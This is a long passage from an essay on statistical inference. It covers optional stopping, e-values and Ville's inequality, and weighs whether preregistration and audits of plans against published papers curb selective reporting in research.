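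## Making the stopping plan irrelevant

Lew and the Bayesians can ignore the stopping plan because their measures of evidence are not error rates. Mayo and Rubin keep error rates, so they have to decide which procedure the rate describes. Statisticians including Glenn Shafer, Vladimir Vovk, Peter Grünwald and Aaditya Ramdas design tests whose Type I error rate stays at or below 5% whenever the researcher stops, so nobody needs to know the plan.

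Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, start from how researchers actually collect data. The lead author of a well-known study claiming that a powerful posture has benefits, who later disowned that conclusion, recalled that her team had tested about 25 people, then 10 more, then 7, then 5, checking the effect along the way. She said this had "seemed like saving money". In a survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether the results were significant. Statisticians have warned against this since the 1940s, with little success. Ramdas and his colleagues would rather give researchers a test that allows it.

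### Betting against the null hypothesis

Suppose someone doubts that white and red eyes are equally common among the flies. Before each catch she can buy a ticket that pays $1.50 for every dollar staked if the fly has white eyes and $0.50 if it has red eyes. If the null hypothesis is true, the ticket pays back $1 on average, so the bet is fair. She starts with $1 and stakes everything she has each time. After nine white-eyed flies and three red-eyed ones she has

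1.5^9 × 0.5^3 ≈ $4.81

Suppose a researcher bets against the null hypothesis at odds that give her no expected profit if it is true. The more she makes, the stronger the evidence against the hypothesis. An *e-value* is the payoff of such a bet per dollar staked. Formally, it is a nonnegative number calculated from the data, with an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A large e-value is evidence against the null hypothesis, as is a small p-value.

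The bettor's running total is a *test martingale*, the capital of someone who starts with $1, makes only fair bets and can never go into debt. A null hypothesis often allows many possibilities, such as an average of zero with any amount of spread. The researcher can then imagine a separate bettor playing against each possibility and report the smallest of their totals. A running total that is an e-value no matter when the researcher stops is called an *e-process*. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, warn that a separate e-value for each sample size does not automatically make an e-process, since a researcher could wait for the largest one. The bets have to be made in sequence, each fair given everything that has happened so far.

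### Why the total rarely reaches 20

Suppose the null hypothesis is true, and the bettor plays until she has $20 or has made 1,000 bets, whichever comes first. Every bet is fair, and a clever choice of when to quit cannot turn fair bets into favourable ones, so over many repetitions she finishes with $1 on average. She never finishes with less than nothing. If she reached $20 in more than one repetition in twenty, those repetitions alone would push the average above $1. Her chance of reaching $20 is therefore at most 1 in 20. The same reasoning applies if the limit is a million bets or a billion, so it also covers a bettor who never gives up. For any target c above 1,

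probability that the total ever reaches c ≤ 1/c

This is *Ville's inequality*, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. A researcher who rejects the null hypothesis once the total reaches 20 has a Type I error rate of at most 5%, no matter how often she checks the data or why she stops. Savage's bound on the zealot with the urn is the same result for a target of 10, because the ratio of the two probabilities is a bettor's capital.

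The inequality also shows what goes wrong for the persistent experimenter, who samples until the average is 1.96 standard errors from zero. Suppose that each observation has a standard deviation of 1 and that a bettor spreads her dollar over possible values of the true average, following a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 around zero. After n observations, with an average z standard errors from zero, she has

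exp(n × z² / (2(n + 1))) / √(n + 1)

At observation 169, with z = 1.96, this comes to about $0.52, so she has lost nearly half of her money on data that are significant by an ordinary test. To reach $20, she needs an average about 3.0 standard errors from zero after 10 observations, 3.6 after 1,000 and 3.9 after 10,000. This threshold rises just fast enough that, if there is no real effect, even a researcher who never stops collecting data has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching it.

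### The twelve flies again

The bettor who made $4.81 had to decide in advance that three-quarters of the flies might have white eyes. Someone without such a guess can spread her dollar evenly over every proportion θ from 0 to 1, which is equivalent to using a uniform prior. She does this by adjusting her bets as she goes. Her first ticket pays $1 for either colour. If the first fly has white eyes, the second ticket pays $1.33 per dollar for white and $0.67 for red. After w white-eyed flies in t catches, she bets as if the chance of another were (w + 1)/(t + 2).

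Her total after twelve flies is the probability of the sequence averaged over all values of θ, divided by its probability under the null hypothesis. The average of θ^9 × (1 − θ)^3 is 9! × 3!/13!, or 1/2860, and the null hypothesis gives the sequence a probability of 1/4096. So

e-value = (1/2860) / (1/4096) = 4096/2860 ≈ 1.43

Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015) point out in *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* that the stopping plan cancels out of this ratio, as it does out of Bayes's rule. The e-value is therefore 1.43 under both plans, whereas the p-values are 0.073 and 0.033.

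The e-value is also much weaker evidence than either p-value. Shafer, Shen and colleagues (2011) show in *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* that one divided by a bettor's final total is a valid p-value for any stopping rule, which here gives 0.70. Part of the gap arises because the two p-values are one-tailed, while the uniform bettor puts half her money on red-eyed majorities. If she bets only on proportions above one half, she finishes with $2.73, which gives a p-value of 0.37.

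A Bayesian would call 1.43 a Bayes factor. When the null hypothesis is a single value and the researcher fixes a prior that adds up to 1 before seeing the data, every Bayes factor against the null is an e-value. But *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, points out that Bayes factors can lose their error control under optional stopping when the null covers many possibilities or the prior depends on the sample size.

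### Plans that nobody has to know

Chugg and his co-authors describe researchers in much the same position as Berger and Wolpert's scientist with the uncertain grant. After a trial of 50 patients, their boss offers to pay for 30 more, but withdraws the offer on hearing that the p-value is 0.1. The p-value is no longer valid, even though the trial stopped at 50 patients as planned.

With e-values, the researchers report what the bettor has after 50 patients. If the boss does pay for more, they multiply that total by the e-value from the new patients. If the first batch has an e-value of 4 and the second has an e-value of 5, the combined e-value is 20. It doesn't matter who decided to collect the second batch or why, because the second bet was fair whatever the first result had been. A different research group can also supply the second batch. The usual ways of pooling p-values assume that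 the researchers would have combined both batches regardless of how the first turned out.

Mayo and Rubin therefore have no reason to disagree about stopping. An auditor who counts every look at the data and a reader who sees only the final report arrive at the same bound of 5%. Barnard, who gave Savage the argument from intentions, might have liked this solution. In a 1947 review of a book on sequential testing, he asked for statisticians to take part in scientists' decisions after each batch of data. Ramdas and his co-authors say their approach suits this better than a stopping rule fixed in advance.

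### The price in power

A test that is valid under every stopping plan is weaker than one that is valid only under a single plan. With twelve flies, the ordinary one-tailed test rejects the null hypothesis if at least ten have white eyes, while the uniform bettor has $20 after twelve flies only if at least eleven do. If three-quarters of the population has white eyes, the ordinary test detects this 39% of the time and the bettor 16% of the time. Being able to stop earlier raises her chance to 18%, because eight white-eyed flies in a row would already give her $28.

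Larger samples show the same pattern. In *Anytime Validity is Free*, Koning and van Meer (2025) report that with 100 observations and a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations, the standard test detects the effect 91% of the time. A bettor who already knows the size of the effect detects it 79% of the time, and one who has to learn it from the data only 47% of the time. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, found 90% and 44% in a similar comparison, and say that the older anytime-valid methods often need nearly twice the sample to match the standard test.

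Ramdas and his co-authors accept that there is a loss but think this comparison is the wrong one, because it assumes that the bettor waits for a fixed sample size, which she doesn't have to do. If she stops as soon as she can reject, she needs about as many observations on average as the standard test, or fewer. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) gives an example with a threshold of 0.01. At 2,676 observations, the standard test had a power of 95% and the sequential test 73%, yet a researcher who let the sequential test run until it rejected used fewer observations on average. This suits a company testing web pages on a stream of visitors, but it is less useful to a psychologist who can afford exactly 100 participants.

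Koning and van Meer argue that even this psychologist can stop early and keep the full power of her planned test. She plans an ordinary test with 100 participants and tracks the probability, given the data so far, that the test will end in rejection if the null hypothesis is true. This probability starts at 0.05 and finishes at 1 or 0. Dividing it by 0.05 gives the capital of a bettor who starts with $1 and ends with $20 or nothing. If the psychologist stops after 60 participants, when the probability is 0.4, she can run a new test on new participants with a threshold of 0.4, and the overall error rate remains 5%.

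Holmes and Walker go further and reject as soon as the predicted probability passes a threshold they find by simulation. Their test matched the standard test's power of 91% with a maximum sample about 2% larger. When they replayed a trial of aspirin in over 19,000 stroke patients, the prediction crossed the threshold after seven months, long before the data were complete.

Both methods need a planned sample size, though, which brings back part of the original problem. A bettor who stakes everything on a test with 100 participants and loses has nothing left to bet, while someone who planned for 200 could continue after seeing the same data. The evidence therefore still depends on which test the researcher chose to bet on, even though the error rate no longer depends on when she stops.

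### The choice of bet

The fly example shows how large this effect can be. Each bet below was fair before anyone caught a fly, and its payoff after the twelve flies is the same under either stopping plan.

| Bet placed before the first fly | Total after the twelve flies |
|---|---|
| $1 spread evenly over all proportions | $1.43 |
| $1 spread evenly over proportions above one half | $2.73 |
| Three-quarters of the flies have white eyes | $4.81 |
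| At least ten of the first twelve have white eyes | $0 |
| At least nine white-eyed flies before the third red-eyed one | $30.57 |

The last two bets are the two ordinary tests written as all-or-nothing bets. The final one has a 67/2048 chance of winning, so it pays 2048/67 dollars, or $30.57, and it leads to rejection. The plan to stop at the third red-eyed fly therefore still matters if the researcher turns it into a bet. A reader who sees only the $30.57 has to trust that she chose that bet before she saw the flies.

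Chugg and his co-authors concede that the amount of evidence depends on how the researcher bets, but reply that researchers can also choose among several p-values, and Bayesians among several priors. This fairly answers the defenders of those methods, but the evidence from an e-value still depends partly on the researcher's choices. For the same reason, a small e-value is not evidence *for* the null hypothesis, because the researcher may have bet badly.

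Ramdas and his co-authors call the betting version of p-hacking *e-hacking*, and write that claiming a bet after the outcome is known is "still humbug". A statistician is e-hacking if they try many bets on the same data and report only the most profitable. So is a noise-blast team that claims a bet on loudness after seeing the results. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026), which reviews how physicists allow for having looked for a signal in many places, makes the same distinction. Anytime-valid methods account for repeated looks over time, but not for a search across many places.

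A researcher can still search many outcomes with e-values if she divides her dollar among them beforehand. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, even when they all come from the same data. If she splits her dollar evenly over twenty outcomes, and one bet grows 20-fold while the others lose everything, she ends with $1 and no evidence. To reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that all twenty nulls are true, she would need that bet to grow 400-fold. This is a form of Bonferroni's correction, and it works only if she reports how many ways she split the dollar.

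### Failures that nobody hears about

Shafer and his co-authors identify a problem that remains even when the researcher places one bet and sticks to it. Suppose an experimenter plans to report a result only if the total reaches 20. If the null hypothesis is true, there is at least a 95% chance that this never happens and no one hears about the experiment. The guarantee covers all repetitions of the experiment, but readers see only the successes. Shafer and his co-authors say that the reported figure is a proper p-value "only if we learn the result no matter what it is". The experimenter doesn't need to have followed a clear stopping rule, provided that he would have reported something in any case.

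If twenty laboratories each test a different true null hypothesis, make only fair bets, and publish only if they multiply their starting stake by 20, the reader is no better off than someone shown only the one significant result out of twenty tests.

Chugg and his co-authors point out that in Pratt's example of the broken instrument, a likelihood ratio between two fully specified hypotheses is the same whether or not the second instrument worked, since every reading was below 100. They do not know whether e-processes for more complicated hypotheses can always have this property. E-processes remove the dependence on whether a researcher would have collected more data, but some may still depend on what the instruments could have recorded.

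### Who uses these tests

Most of the theory is recent. Ramdas and his co-authors say that until 2017 there was no general method for null hypotheses that cover many possibilities, and according to the preface to *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, many potential users do not know what an e-value is. The tests were first used in online experiments and clinical trials but have since spread to other fields. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) applies them to surveys that ask people to choose between profiles, so that researchers can stop recruiting respondents when the answer is clear. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) uses them to monitor whether forecasters' probabilities are reliable. Forecasts that look several periods ahead need a modified method, because the simple product of bets is not valid for them.

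Anytime-valid testing may be a smaller change for clinical trials than it looks. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that tests built from successive e-values are formally equivalent to tools trial statisticians already use to modify a trial partway through.

These tests resolve Barnard's original complaint about the stopping plan without giving up error rates. They don't address the choice of hypothesis, the choice of bet or the decision to publish. Ramdas and his co-authors suggest that journals ask researchers to register their bet before they collect data. Every bet is the best one for some alternative to the null hypothesis, so referees could ask whether that alternative is plausible. A researcher who registered a bet on at least nine white-eyed flies before the third red-eyed one would have to explain why she expected so many.

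## Can outsiders find out what the researcher intended and did?

A registered bet protects readers only if someone can check that the researcher placed it before seeing the data. To carry out Mayo's audit, an auditor also has to know how many tests the researcher ran and when she planned to stop, and may have to know what she would have done with different data. Barnard thought that a stopping plan was locked up in the experimenter's head. If he was right, nobody can carry out the audit, even if it is justified.

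### Evidence about intentions

The philosopher Samuel Fletcher argued in 2019 that intentions are much less hidden than Barnard supposed. In most systems of criminal law, punishment depends partly on what the offender meant to do, which prosecutors establish from the defendant's own account and from the consequences anyone would have expected of the act. Listeners also infer intentions all the time. Someone who hears "Can you lift your feet?" from a person pushing a vacuum cleaner takes it as a request. Psychologists measure intentions with questionnaires, and the answers correlate with what people later do. Fletcher asks why anyone who rejects ordinary evidence about a stopping rule would accept a scientist's report of the data, which readers also take on trust.

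He adds that a stopping rule is part of an experiment's design. If we replace "intention" with "experimental design" in Barnard's remark, it becomes plainly false, because scientists routinely publish their designs, including what they might have observed but did not. Howson and Urbach object that someone repeating an experiment need not wear the same colour of shoes, so we need a reason to count the stopping rule among the details that matter. Fletcher replies that lacking a reason to include it is not a reason to leave it out. This exchange is about whether the rule matters, and people who disagree about that can still agree that the rule can be known.

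Howson and Urbach also describe two scientists who run a trial together while privately following different stopping rules. One plans to stop after twelve flies and the other after the third red-eyed fly, and the twelfth fly is the third with red eyes. Fletcher thinks this evidence is ambiguous but not unknowable, because a researcher can analyse the data under each plausible rule and report what the results have in common. He also suggests asking how the two scientists work together. Equals would probably stop as soon as either wanted to, which gives a p-value of 0.033. If they would have continued until both wanted to stop, the p-value is 0.073.

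But the two scientists may never have discussed what they would do if they disagreed. A court can usually find out what a defendant meant when he acted, but an auditor who asks how the scientists would have settled a disagreement that never arose may find that there is no answer, even for them. The noise-blast team tested loudness because the groups seemed to differ in loudness, and there may also be no answer to what it would have tested otherwise. Fletcher makes a good case that outsiders can find out what researchers planned, but his examples don't help when the researchers never made a plan.

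### False and incomplete stopping rules

Sprenger thinks that lying about a stopping rule is safer for a researcher than faking data, because replications can expose fake data but not the lie. In his example, a malicious experimenter plans 46 trials but reports that she meant to stop at the seventeenth failure.

Fletcher answers with the case of Joseph Weber, a physicist who reported detecting gravitational waves in the 1960s and 1970s. Many other groups tried and failed to replicate his results. Weber had not faked his data, and he had made his design and analysis available, partly through direct contact with other researchers, so they could find out how he decided when to record and which outliers to leave out. By 1977 other physicists no longer took his gravitational-wave experiments seriously, though they did not hold this against his other work. Fletcher concludes that replication is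 a check on experimental designs as well as data.

Weber's case shows that scientists can discredit a result that came from a bad design, but Weber had told them his rules. If others repeat the malicious experimenter's study, stopping at the seventeenth failure, and find nothing, they will conclude that her result was a fluke. An honest experimenter who had planned to stop there would sometimes get flukes too, so the failed replications would not reveal the lie. The ordinary evidence that Fletcher describes is more likely to expose her. She may have budgeted for 46 trials in her grant application, or a referee may ask why anyone would choose to stop at the seventeenth failure.

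Sprenger also doubts that an honest researcher could state a complete stopping rule, and he notes that no journal article with p-values adjusts its rule for lost funding or broken equipment. Fletcher replies that the researcher needs only the probability that the experiment stops at each point, not a list of causes, just as she can analyse the flies without describing how she caught each one. An approximate probability will do. If there is a one in a thousand chance after each of the twelve flies that some accident ends the experiment, the p-value under the twelve-fly plan changes from 0.073 to 0.072. Fletcher compares leaving out such accidents to ignoring tiny forces when calculating the path of a projectile.

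This reply works well for accidents unrelated to the results. It is harder to model a trial that doctors may halt because patients seem to be doing very well or very badly, but statisticians have developed methods for this since the 1940s.

For some experiments, nobody recorded the stopping rule. Sprenger argues that anyone who thinks the rule matters has to stay silent about such data, which wastes "a great deal of what reality tells us". Fletcher suggests asking the experimenter's colleagues or students, analysing the data under several plausible rules, or repeating the experiment. He admits that this takes more work and can lead to vaguer conclusions. He thinks applied researchers are likely to find the saved effort the most persuasive argument for ignoring stopping rules, but he doesn't consider it a reason to believe that the rules are irrelevant.

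### Putting the plan on record

Researchers can spare outsiders most of this work through *preregistration*, which means lodging a public, time-stamped plan of the hypotheses and analyses before analysing the data. It started with clinical trials. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the first registries were meant to help doctors and patients find trials in progress, and people soon recognised that they could also reduce biased reporting. Many countries now require researchers to register clinical trials. Psychologists and economists have begun to preregister studies voluntarily, and the American Economic Association opened a registry for randomised trials in 2013.

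The record is useful because the researcher cannot quietly edit it. On the repository PsychArchives, a researcher who wants to change a plan before having access to the data submits a new version with its own time stamp, and the old one stays on record. PsychArchives' *Update your preregistration* tells researchers to report any later deviations when they submit the manuscript. In a *registered report*, reviewers assess the plan before data collection and the journal commits to publishing the results, which also helps prevent experimenters from reporting only successes.

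An ordinary plan doesn't show when or why a researcher departed from it. Meta-Research Center's *Multi-Stage Registration* illustrates this with the example of Reggie, who recruits extra participants and removes some data before running any analysis. He reports both changes, but readers have only his word that he made them before he looked at the results. If he registers in stages, he has a time-stamped log of each change and the reason for it. Rubin cites another proposal, which is to register computer code that analyses the data and evaluates the prediction automatically. This leaves the researcher less room for undisclosed choices.

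If Sprenger's experimenter had registered a plan for 46 trials, she could not have told her lie. She would have had to register the false plan in advance, before she knew that it would help her. (She could still cheat by collecting the data first and registering afterwards. Economists face this problem whenever they register analyses of data that already exist.)

In *The Value of Preregistration for Psychological Science*, Lakens (2019) gives the fullest philosophical defence of preregistration, arguing that its goal is to let other people evaluate the severity of a test, meaning its capacity to show that a prediction is false. In lecture slides, Lakens (2025) adds that registering a study does not make it better or worse "as long as researchers are perfectly honest". On this view, preregistration is for readers who cannot tell whether a researcher was honest, which is the situation Barnard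 described. Lakens also says that the value of preregistration depends on one's philosophy of science, since it helps people who put more trust in claims that have passed severe tests.

Mayo agrees. In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (Error Statistics, 2026), she describes such arrangements as part of an "anti-deceit epistemology", but she does not think researchers must register every hypothesis. For example, after somebody dented her 1976 Camaro, she searched for a car whose tail fin matched the dent. She had used the dent to arrive at her hypothesis about what hit the car, but it was still good evidence, because practically nothing except a fin of that type could have left that mark.

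She also sees a tension between the popularity of preregistration and statistical methods that ignore error rates. The statistician Richard Royall, who based his account of evidence on likelihoods, thought that the probability of misleading evidence matters when planning a study but is "not relevant for interpreting the results". Bayesians have another use for a registry, however. Krino, the regulator who suspected Mammona of hiding a pilot study, could have looked it up if Mammona had been required to register it.

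### Comparing plans with papers

A public plan helps only if someone compares it with the published paper, and few people do. *The Uptake of Preregistration*, a recent study of sports science, cites an analysis of 201 preregistered articles in the *PLOS* journals, which publish their peer reviews. It found that 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the preregistration, and 10% discussed how it related to the manuscript. Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *RegCheck*, cite a survey in which 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial registry in the previous two years. They attribute the low rate to the labour involved and have built software to reduce it. The user chooses which features to compare, such as the sample size, and the program finds the relevant passages in both documents. A language model then assesses whether the passages agree, and the user can check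 its assessment against them.

Researchers who compare plans with papers nearly always find differences. In the sports science study, more than two-thirds of the preregistered articles reported hypotheses that were not in the plan. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes an analysis of 92 preregistered studies with published papers, only 15 of which had fully kept to their plans. In *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (2024), Van den Akker and colleagues examined 300 psychology studies and found mismatches mainly in data collection, statistical models and the criteria for excluding participants.

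*Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology*, an earlier study, compared 459 psychology preregistrations with the corresponding articles. It found that 52% of the studies had left out a planned hypothesis, 57% had added an unplanned one, and 18% had changed the direction of a prediction. The researchers expected the added and changed hypotheses to be statistically significant more often than the others, as would happen if people adjusted their hypotheses to fit their results, but they did not find sufficient evidence of this.

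*Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed audit, though one of the smallest. It covers every article published with a "Preregistered" badge in *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. Eleven of the articles' 38 plans were unusable, four because it was unclear which document was the final plan and seven because they lacked basic details, usually the statistical analysis. Two raters compared the remaining 27 plans with the published studies on six features. Two studies followed their plans throughout, one disclosed every deviation, and 24 had at least one undisclosed deviation. Thirteen had undisclosed changes to the analysis, and twelve to the exclusion criteria.

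Claesen and her colleagues then sent their judgements to the papers' authors, who persuaded them to change 14 of 162. Some disagreements remained about what counts as a deviation. Several authors had removed duplicate internet addresses from online surveys without mentioning it in the plan or the paper, because they considered this standard practice.

This kind of audit can show that a researcher departed from a plan without saying so, but not whether the departure affected the result. One team in the sample had planned to test 80 children, recruited one too many by mistake, and said so. The audit counted this as a deviation, as it would count a completely different analysis. Deviations from vague plans are harder to detect, because the raters gave the benefit of the doubt wherever the plan and the paper were compatible. Comparing a paper with its plan also cannot reveal a test that the researcher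 neither planned nor reported.

Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2016), in *Underreporting in Psychology Experiments*, got around this last problem by using a grant programme that runs survey experiments for researchers and publishes the questionnaires and data. The programme limits how many questions each researcher can ask, so every question probably had a purpose. Of 32 published psychology studies, 41% left out at least one experimental condition and 72% left out at least one outcome. For 17 of the studies, Franco and her colleagues used the data to run the missing tests. The median p-value was 0.02 for the reported tests and 0.35 for the unreported ones. About two-thirds of the reported tests were significant, compared with about a quarter of the unreported ones, and the reported effects were roughly twice as large as the unreported effects.

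These figures are direct evidence of selective reporting, but Franco and her colleagues could not be certain that the researchers had run the missing tests. A researcher might have glanced at the averages and run only the tests that looked promising. For an error statistician this makes little difference, because the selection depends on the data in both cases. The design also cannot detect optional stopping, dropped participants or different choices of control variables, since none of these appears in a questionnaire. Franco and her colleagues think selective reporting is probably worse elsewhere, because the researchers they studied knew that their data would become public.

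### Does registering a study change its results?

If preregistration prevents p-hacking, registered studies should report fewer positive results than unregistered ones. *Study preregistration* compares the two in parapsychology, using a registry whose staff review each plan before posting it permanently, and finds a difference. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) summarises three earlier comparisons in psychology that also found a difference.

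| Comparison | Positive results in registered studies | Positive results in other studies |
|---|---|---|
| *Study preregistration* (parapsychology) | 16% | 46.6% |
| Scheel and colleagues (registered reports only) | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | 64% | 79% |

Van den Akker and his colleagues then matched 193 psychology studies that had won a preregistration prize or badge with 193 related studies that had not been preregistered. The preregistered studies did not have fewer positive results or smaller effects, and the team concluded that there was no "robust evidence" that preregistration prevents p-hacking.

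Registered reports, which have the largest gap in the table, also come with a promise of publication, so some of the gap must reflect negative results that would otherwise have gone unpublished. None of the comparisons can separate the effect of the plan from the habits of people who choose to register, who may be more careful or may test riskier ideas. The comparisons also cannot show whether any particular paper is sound.

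In economics, Abel Brodeur and colleagues (2024) looked for traces of p-hacking in 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials published in 15 leading journals between 2018 and 2021. If researchers keep adjusting their analyses until a result is significant, too many test statistics will fall just above the threshold and too few just below it. They found no meaningful difference between registered and unregistered trials, but significantly less p-hacking in registered trials whose researchers had also filed a complete analysis plan. A registry entry may give little more than the main outcomes and the sample size, which leaves researchers free to choose the analysis later. The method requires a large collection of results, because a single statistic just above the threshold doesn't show p-hacking, and journals that reject near misses can produce a similar pattern.

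### Plans that researchers may change

Rubin accepts that a detailed plan helps outsiders judge severity in Mayo's sense, but only if the researcher treats it as binding. Advocates of preregistration usually recommend "a plan, not a prison", and Rubin argues that a non-binding plan leaves the error rate unknown.

Rubin gives the example of a researcher who plans to compare two groups with Student's t-test, which assumes that scores are equally spread out in both. If the spreads turn out to be unequal, she switches to Welch's t-test, which does not need this assumption. This is good practice, and she is not fishing for a result. Over imagined repetitions of the study, though, her procedure includes both tests, and Rubin counts both towards its familywise error rate. Other samples would bring other surprises, which might call for more tests. Nobody can say how many, so k, the number of tests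 in the formula 1 − (1 − 0.05)^k, is unknown. Mayo holds that severity is low when nobody can compute the error rate even approximately, and an auditor could have judged it low without any plan. Rubin's argument applies even to a study that followed its plan exactly, if the researcher would have departed from the plan on different data.

He cites audits from five fields to show that researchers treat their plans as adjustable. They include an audit by Claesen and her colleagues and a meta-analysis of 1,113 mainly clinical trials, in which between 41% and 75% of studies had an outcome that did not match the plan. On average, about three-quarters of preregistered studies contained a deviation.

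Mayo could answer that the error rate should describe the experiment that actually took place, which here used Welch's test. Rubin replies that repetitions of that experiment would also produce surprises. If the researcher allows no further changes, her test will be invalid for some samples, and if she allows them, the error rate is unknown again. He thinks preregistration suits settings such as industrial quality control, where people understand their procedures thoroughly. He worries that in science it discourages researchers from abandoning a plan when they should.

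Lakens disagrees, arguing in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024) that a deviation can raise the severity of a test as well as lower it, and can make the conclusion more valid. He recommends that researchers explain each change and show what other defensible analyses would have found. Claesen and her colleagues quote a team that did this after excluding four participants who clearly had not followed the instructions, a situation its plan did not cover. The team reported that including them would not have changed any of the results, so the exclusion cannot have produced the finding. Rubin objects that Lakens ignores the tests that other samples would have called for, and this check does cover only the data in hand.

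But Rubin's formula treats every possible change as another chance of a false positive, and his own example shows that this is too pessimistic. When two groups are the same size, Student's and Welch's tests calculate the same t, and Welch's threshold for significance is never lower. Sometimes switching to Welch's test therefore cannot produce a higher error rate than always using Student's. With unequal groups, it may. The most harmful changes are those that depend on whether the result looks good, and a plan helps readers spot them. Some of the deviations in Rubin's three-quarters are as harmless as the extra child. Mayo asks only for an approximate error rate, so a plan that rules out most of the harmful changes is worth much more to her than no plan, even if she cannot quantify the rest exactly.

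Sarfati and Vilfort (2025), in *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans*, offer a mathematical solution. They agree with Rubin that the usual calculations go wrong even when an honest researcher departs from her plan after seeing the data, because she would have reported the extra estimate only if she had gotten certain results. They ask her to state which results those are, and call them the *deviation set*. She then needs to compare the extra estimate only with what chance would produce within that set.

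Suppose a researcher reports an unplanned estimate only because it is significant at the 0.05 level. It is 2.2 standard errors from zero, so the ordinary p-value is 0.028. But she would have reported only estimates more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the null hypothesis is true, 56% of those are at least as far from zero as hers, so the corrected p-value is 0.56. If her estimate had been 4 standard errors from zero, the corrected p-value would be 0.0013, which is still strong evidence. No correction is necessary if her reason for reporting the estimate had nothing to do with the data, such as a mistake in the plan or a new statistical method that became available.

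The researcher has to say only when she would have reported this test, without counting all the tests she might have run. This answers much of Rubin's objection. If she can describe only the part of the deviation set close to her actual results, the conclusion is less precise but still valid.

Sarfati and Vilfort tried the method on a 2021 study of sleep among the urban poor. The study's researchers had registered daily net savings as the main savings measure, but decided that deposits were a better measure after finding that participants withdrew large sums just before the study ended. Sarfati and Vilfort worked out three plausible deviation sets from the paper's text. The correction ranged from nothing to an economically important change, depending on which set they used.

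They had to work out those sets because the paper did not state them. A researcher who does state a set is again making a claim about what she would have done with other data, and if she wants a small correction, she can describe a set that produces one. Sarfati and Vilfort suggest that readers check how much the conclusion changes under other plausible sets, and that journals agree on a default, such as assuming that authors report an unplanned finding only when it is significant at the 5% level.

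## What settles which test was run

Suppose we know exactly what a researcher planned, what she did, what she would have done with different data, and how she worded her report. Mayo and Rubin could still give her different error rates, because they disagree about which of these facts help determine which test she ran. In most studies all four imply the same test, so philosophers and statisticians have looked for unusual cases in which they imply different ones.

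### Two pollsters with different plans

In Howson and Urbach's example, two scientists have different private stopping rules, but almost everything else is the same. In Livengood's version, he polls voters with a colleague, Sally, and they have never discussed when to stop. Sally plans to interview 50 people, while he plans to continue until he has found 19 supporters of a candidate. The fiftieth person is the nineteenth supporter, so both stop there. The one-tailed p-value is 0.0595 under Sally's plan and 0.0427 under his.

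Howson and Urbach say information about such private plans has "no inductive relevance whatever" here. The case supports their view because the two plans led to the same questions, the same respondents and one sheet of answers. Most people would say the pair ran one experiment, and one experiment cannot provide two different amounts of evidence.

Livengood thinks there is a respectable case for saying that he and Sally ran two different experiments. He compares them to a statue and the clay it is made of, which philosophers often count as two things in the same place because the clay could survive being squashed and the statue could not. Sally's experiment could have included more than 19 supporters but no more than 50 voters, while his could have included more than 50 voters but no more than 19 supporters. If the two differ in what could have happened in them, they are different experiments.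 The pollsters' intentions make them different, and he finds nothing strange in that, since people make experiments on purpose. Psychologists have found that people classify an ordinary object differently when they hear what its designer meant it to do.

One way to resist this is to deny that anyone makes experiments. People can repeat an experiment, as they can a tune, and the philosopher Julian Dodd holds that composers discover tunes rather than create them. If the same is true of experiments, an experiment is a pattern that anyone might carry out, whatever their intentions. Livengood answers that games, recipes and laws are also repeatable patterns, and people invent those. But he grants in a footnote that it is hard to see why anyone would need a particular stopping plan to perform a particular experiment. Someone could interview the same people with no plan and stop when she got bored.

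Even if there were two experiments, they might provide the same evidence, as the referee's example of the red and blue hats showed. Livengood accepts this, though he notes that nobody starts out thinking hats matter to the evidence, whereas many people think stopping rules do. There is also a practical reason not to rely on the number of experiments, since anyone combining several polls to estimate the candidate's support would have to count these 50 voters only once, however many experiments took place.

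It is more useful to ask what would have happened if the two plans had conflicted. They would have conflicted if, for example, only 17 of the first 50 people had supported the candidate. If Sally would then have gone home and her colleague would have carried on alone, each plan describes a real procedure, so two tests shared the same data and both p-values are correct. But if the poll needed both of them, neither plan describes what would have happened. As with the flies, the p-value then depends on whether they would have stopped when either wanted to (0.0427) or only when both did (0.0595).

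Fletcher calls the example ambiguous for this reason, and adds that one case in which a stopping rule did not matter could not show that stopping rules never matter. If one of the two pollsters were senior, the other would probably have given way, and the senior pollster's plan would be the one to use.

Fletcher's answer fits Mayo's approach well, and it makes private plans less important than Mayo's critics suppose. A plan affects the error rate only by changing what the pair would have done. If Sally always gives way to her colleague, even a firm plan of hers has no effect on how often their poll would reject a true null hypothesis.

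The pollsters' case is less trouble for the other positions. Under the likelihood principle, 19 supporters among 50 voters is the same evidence for everyone. On Rubin's approach, the report determines which test was run, so the p-value is 0.0595 for a paper that mentions a sample of 50 and 0.0427 for one that describes stopping at the nineteenth supporter. If the pollsters published separately, each could be right about the test in their own paper.

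### A meter that nobody needed

In Pratt's story of the broken instrument, by contrast, plans play little part and no one disputes what the researcher did. Tokdar, in *Notes 9. The Likelihood Principle*, retells it with an engineer who measures the voltages of a random sample of electron tubes on a meter that stops at 100. The readings run from 75 to 99 volts, with an average of 87 and a standard deviation of 4. A statistician calculates the usual interval for the true average, but wants a new analysis after learning that a second meter was broken and that the engineer would not have waited for a repair.

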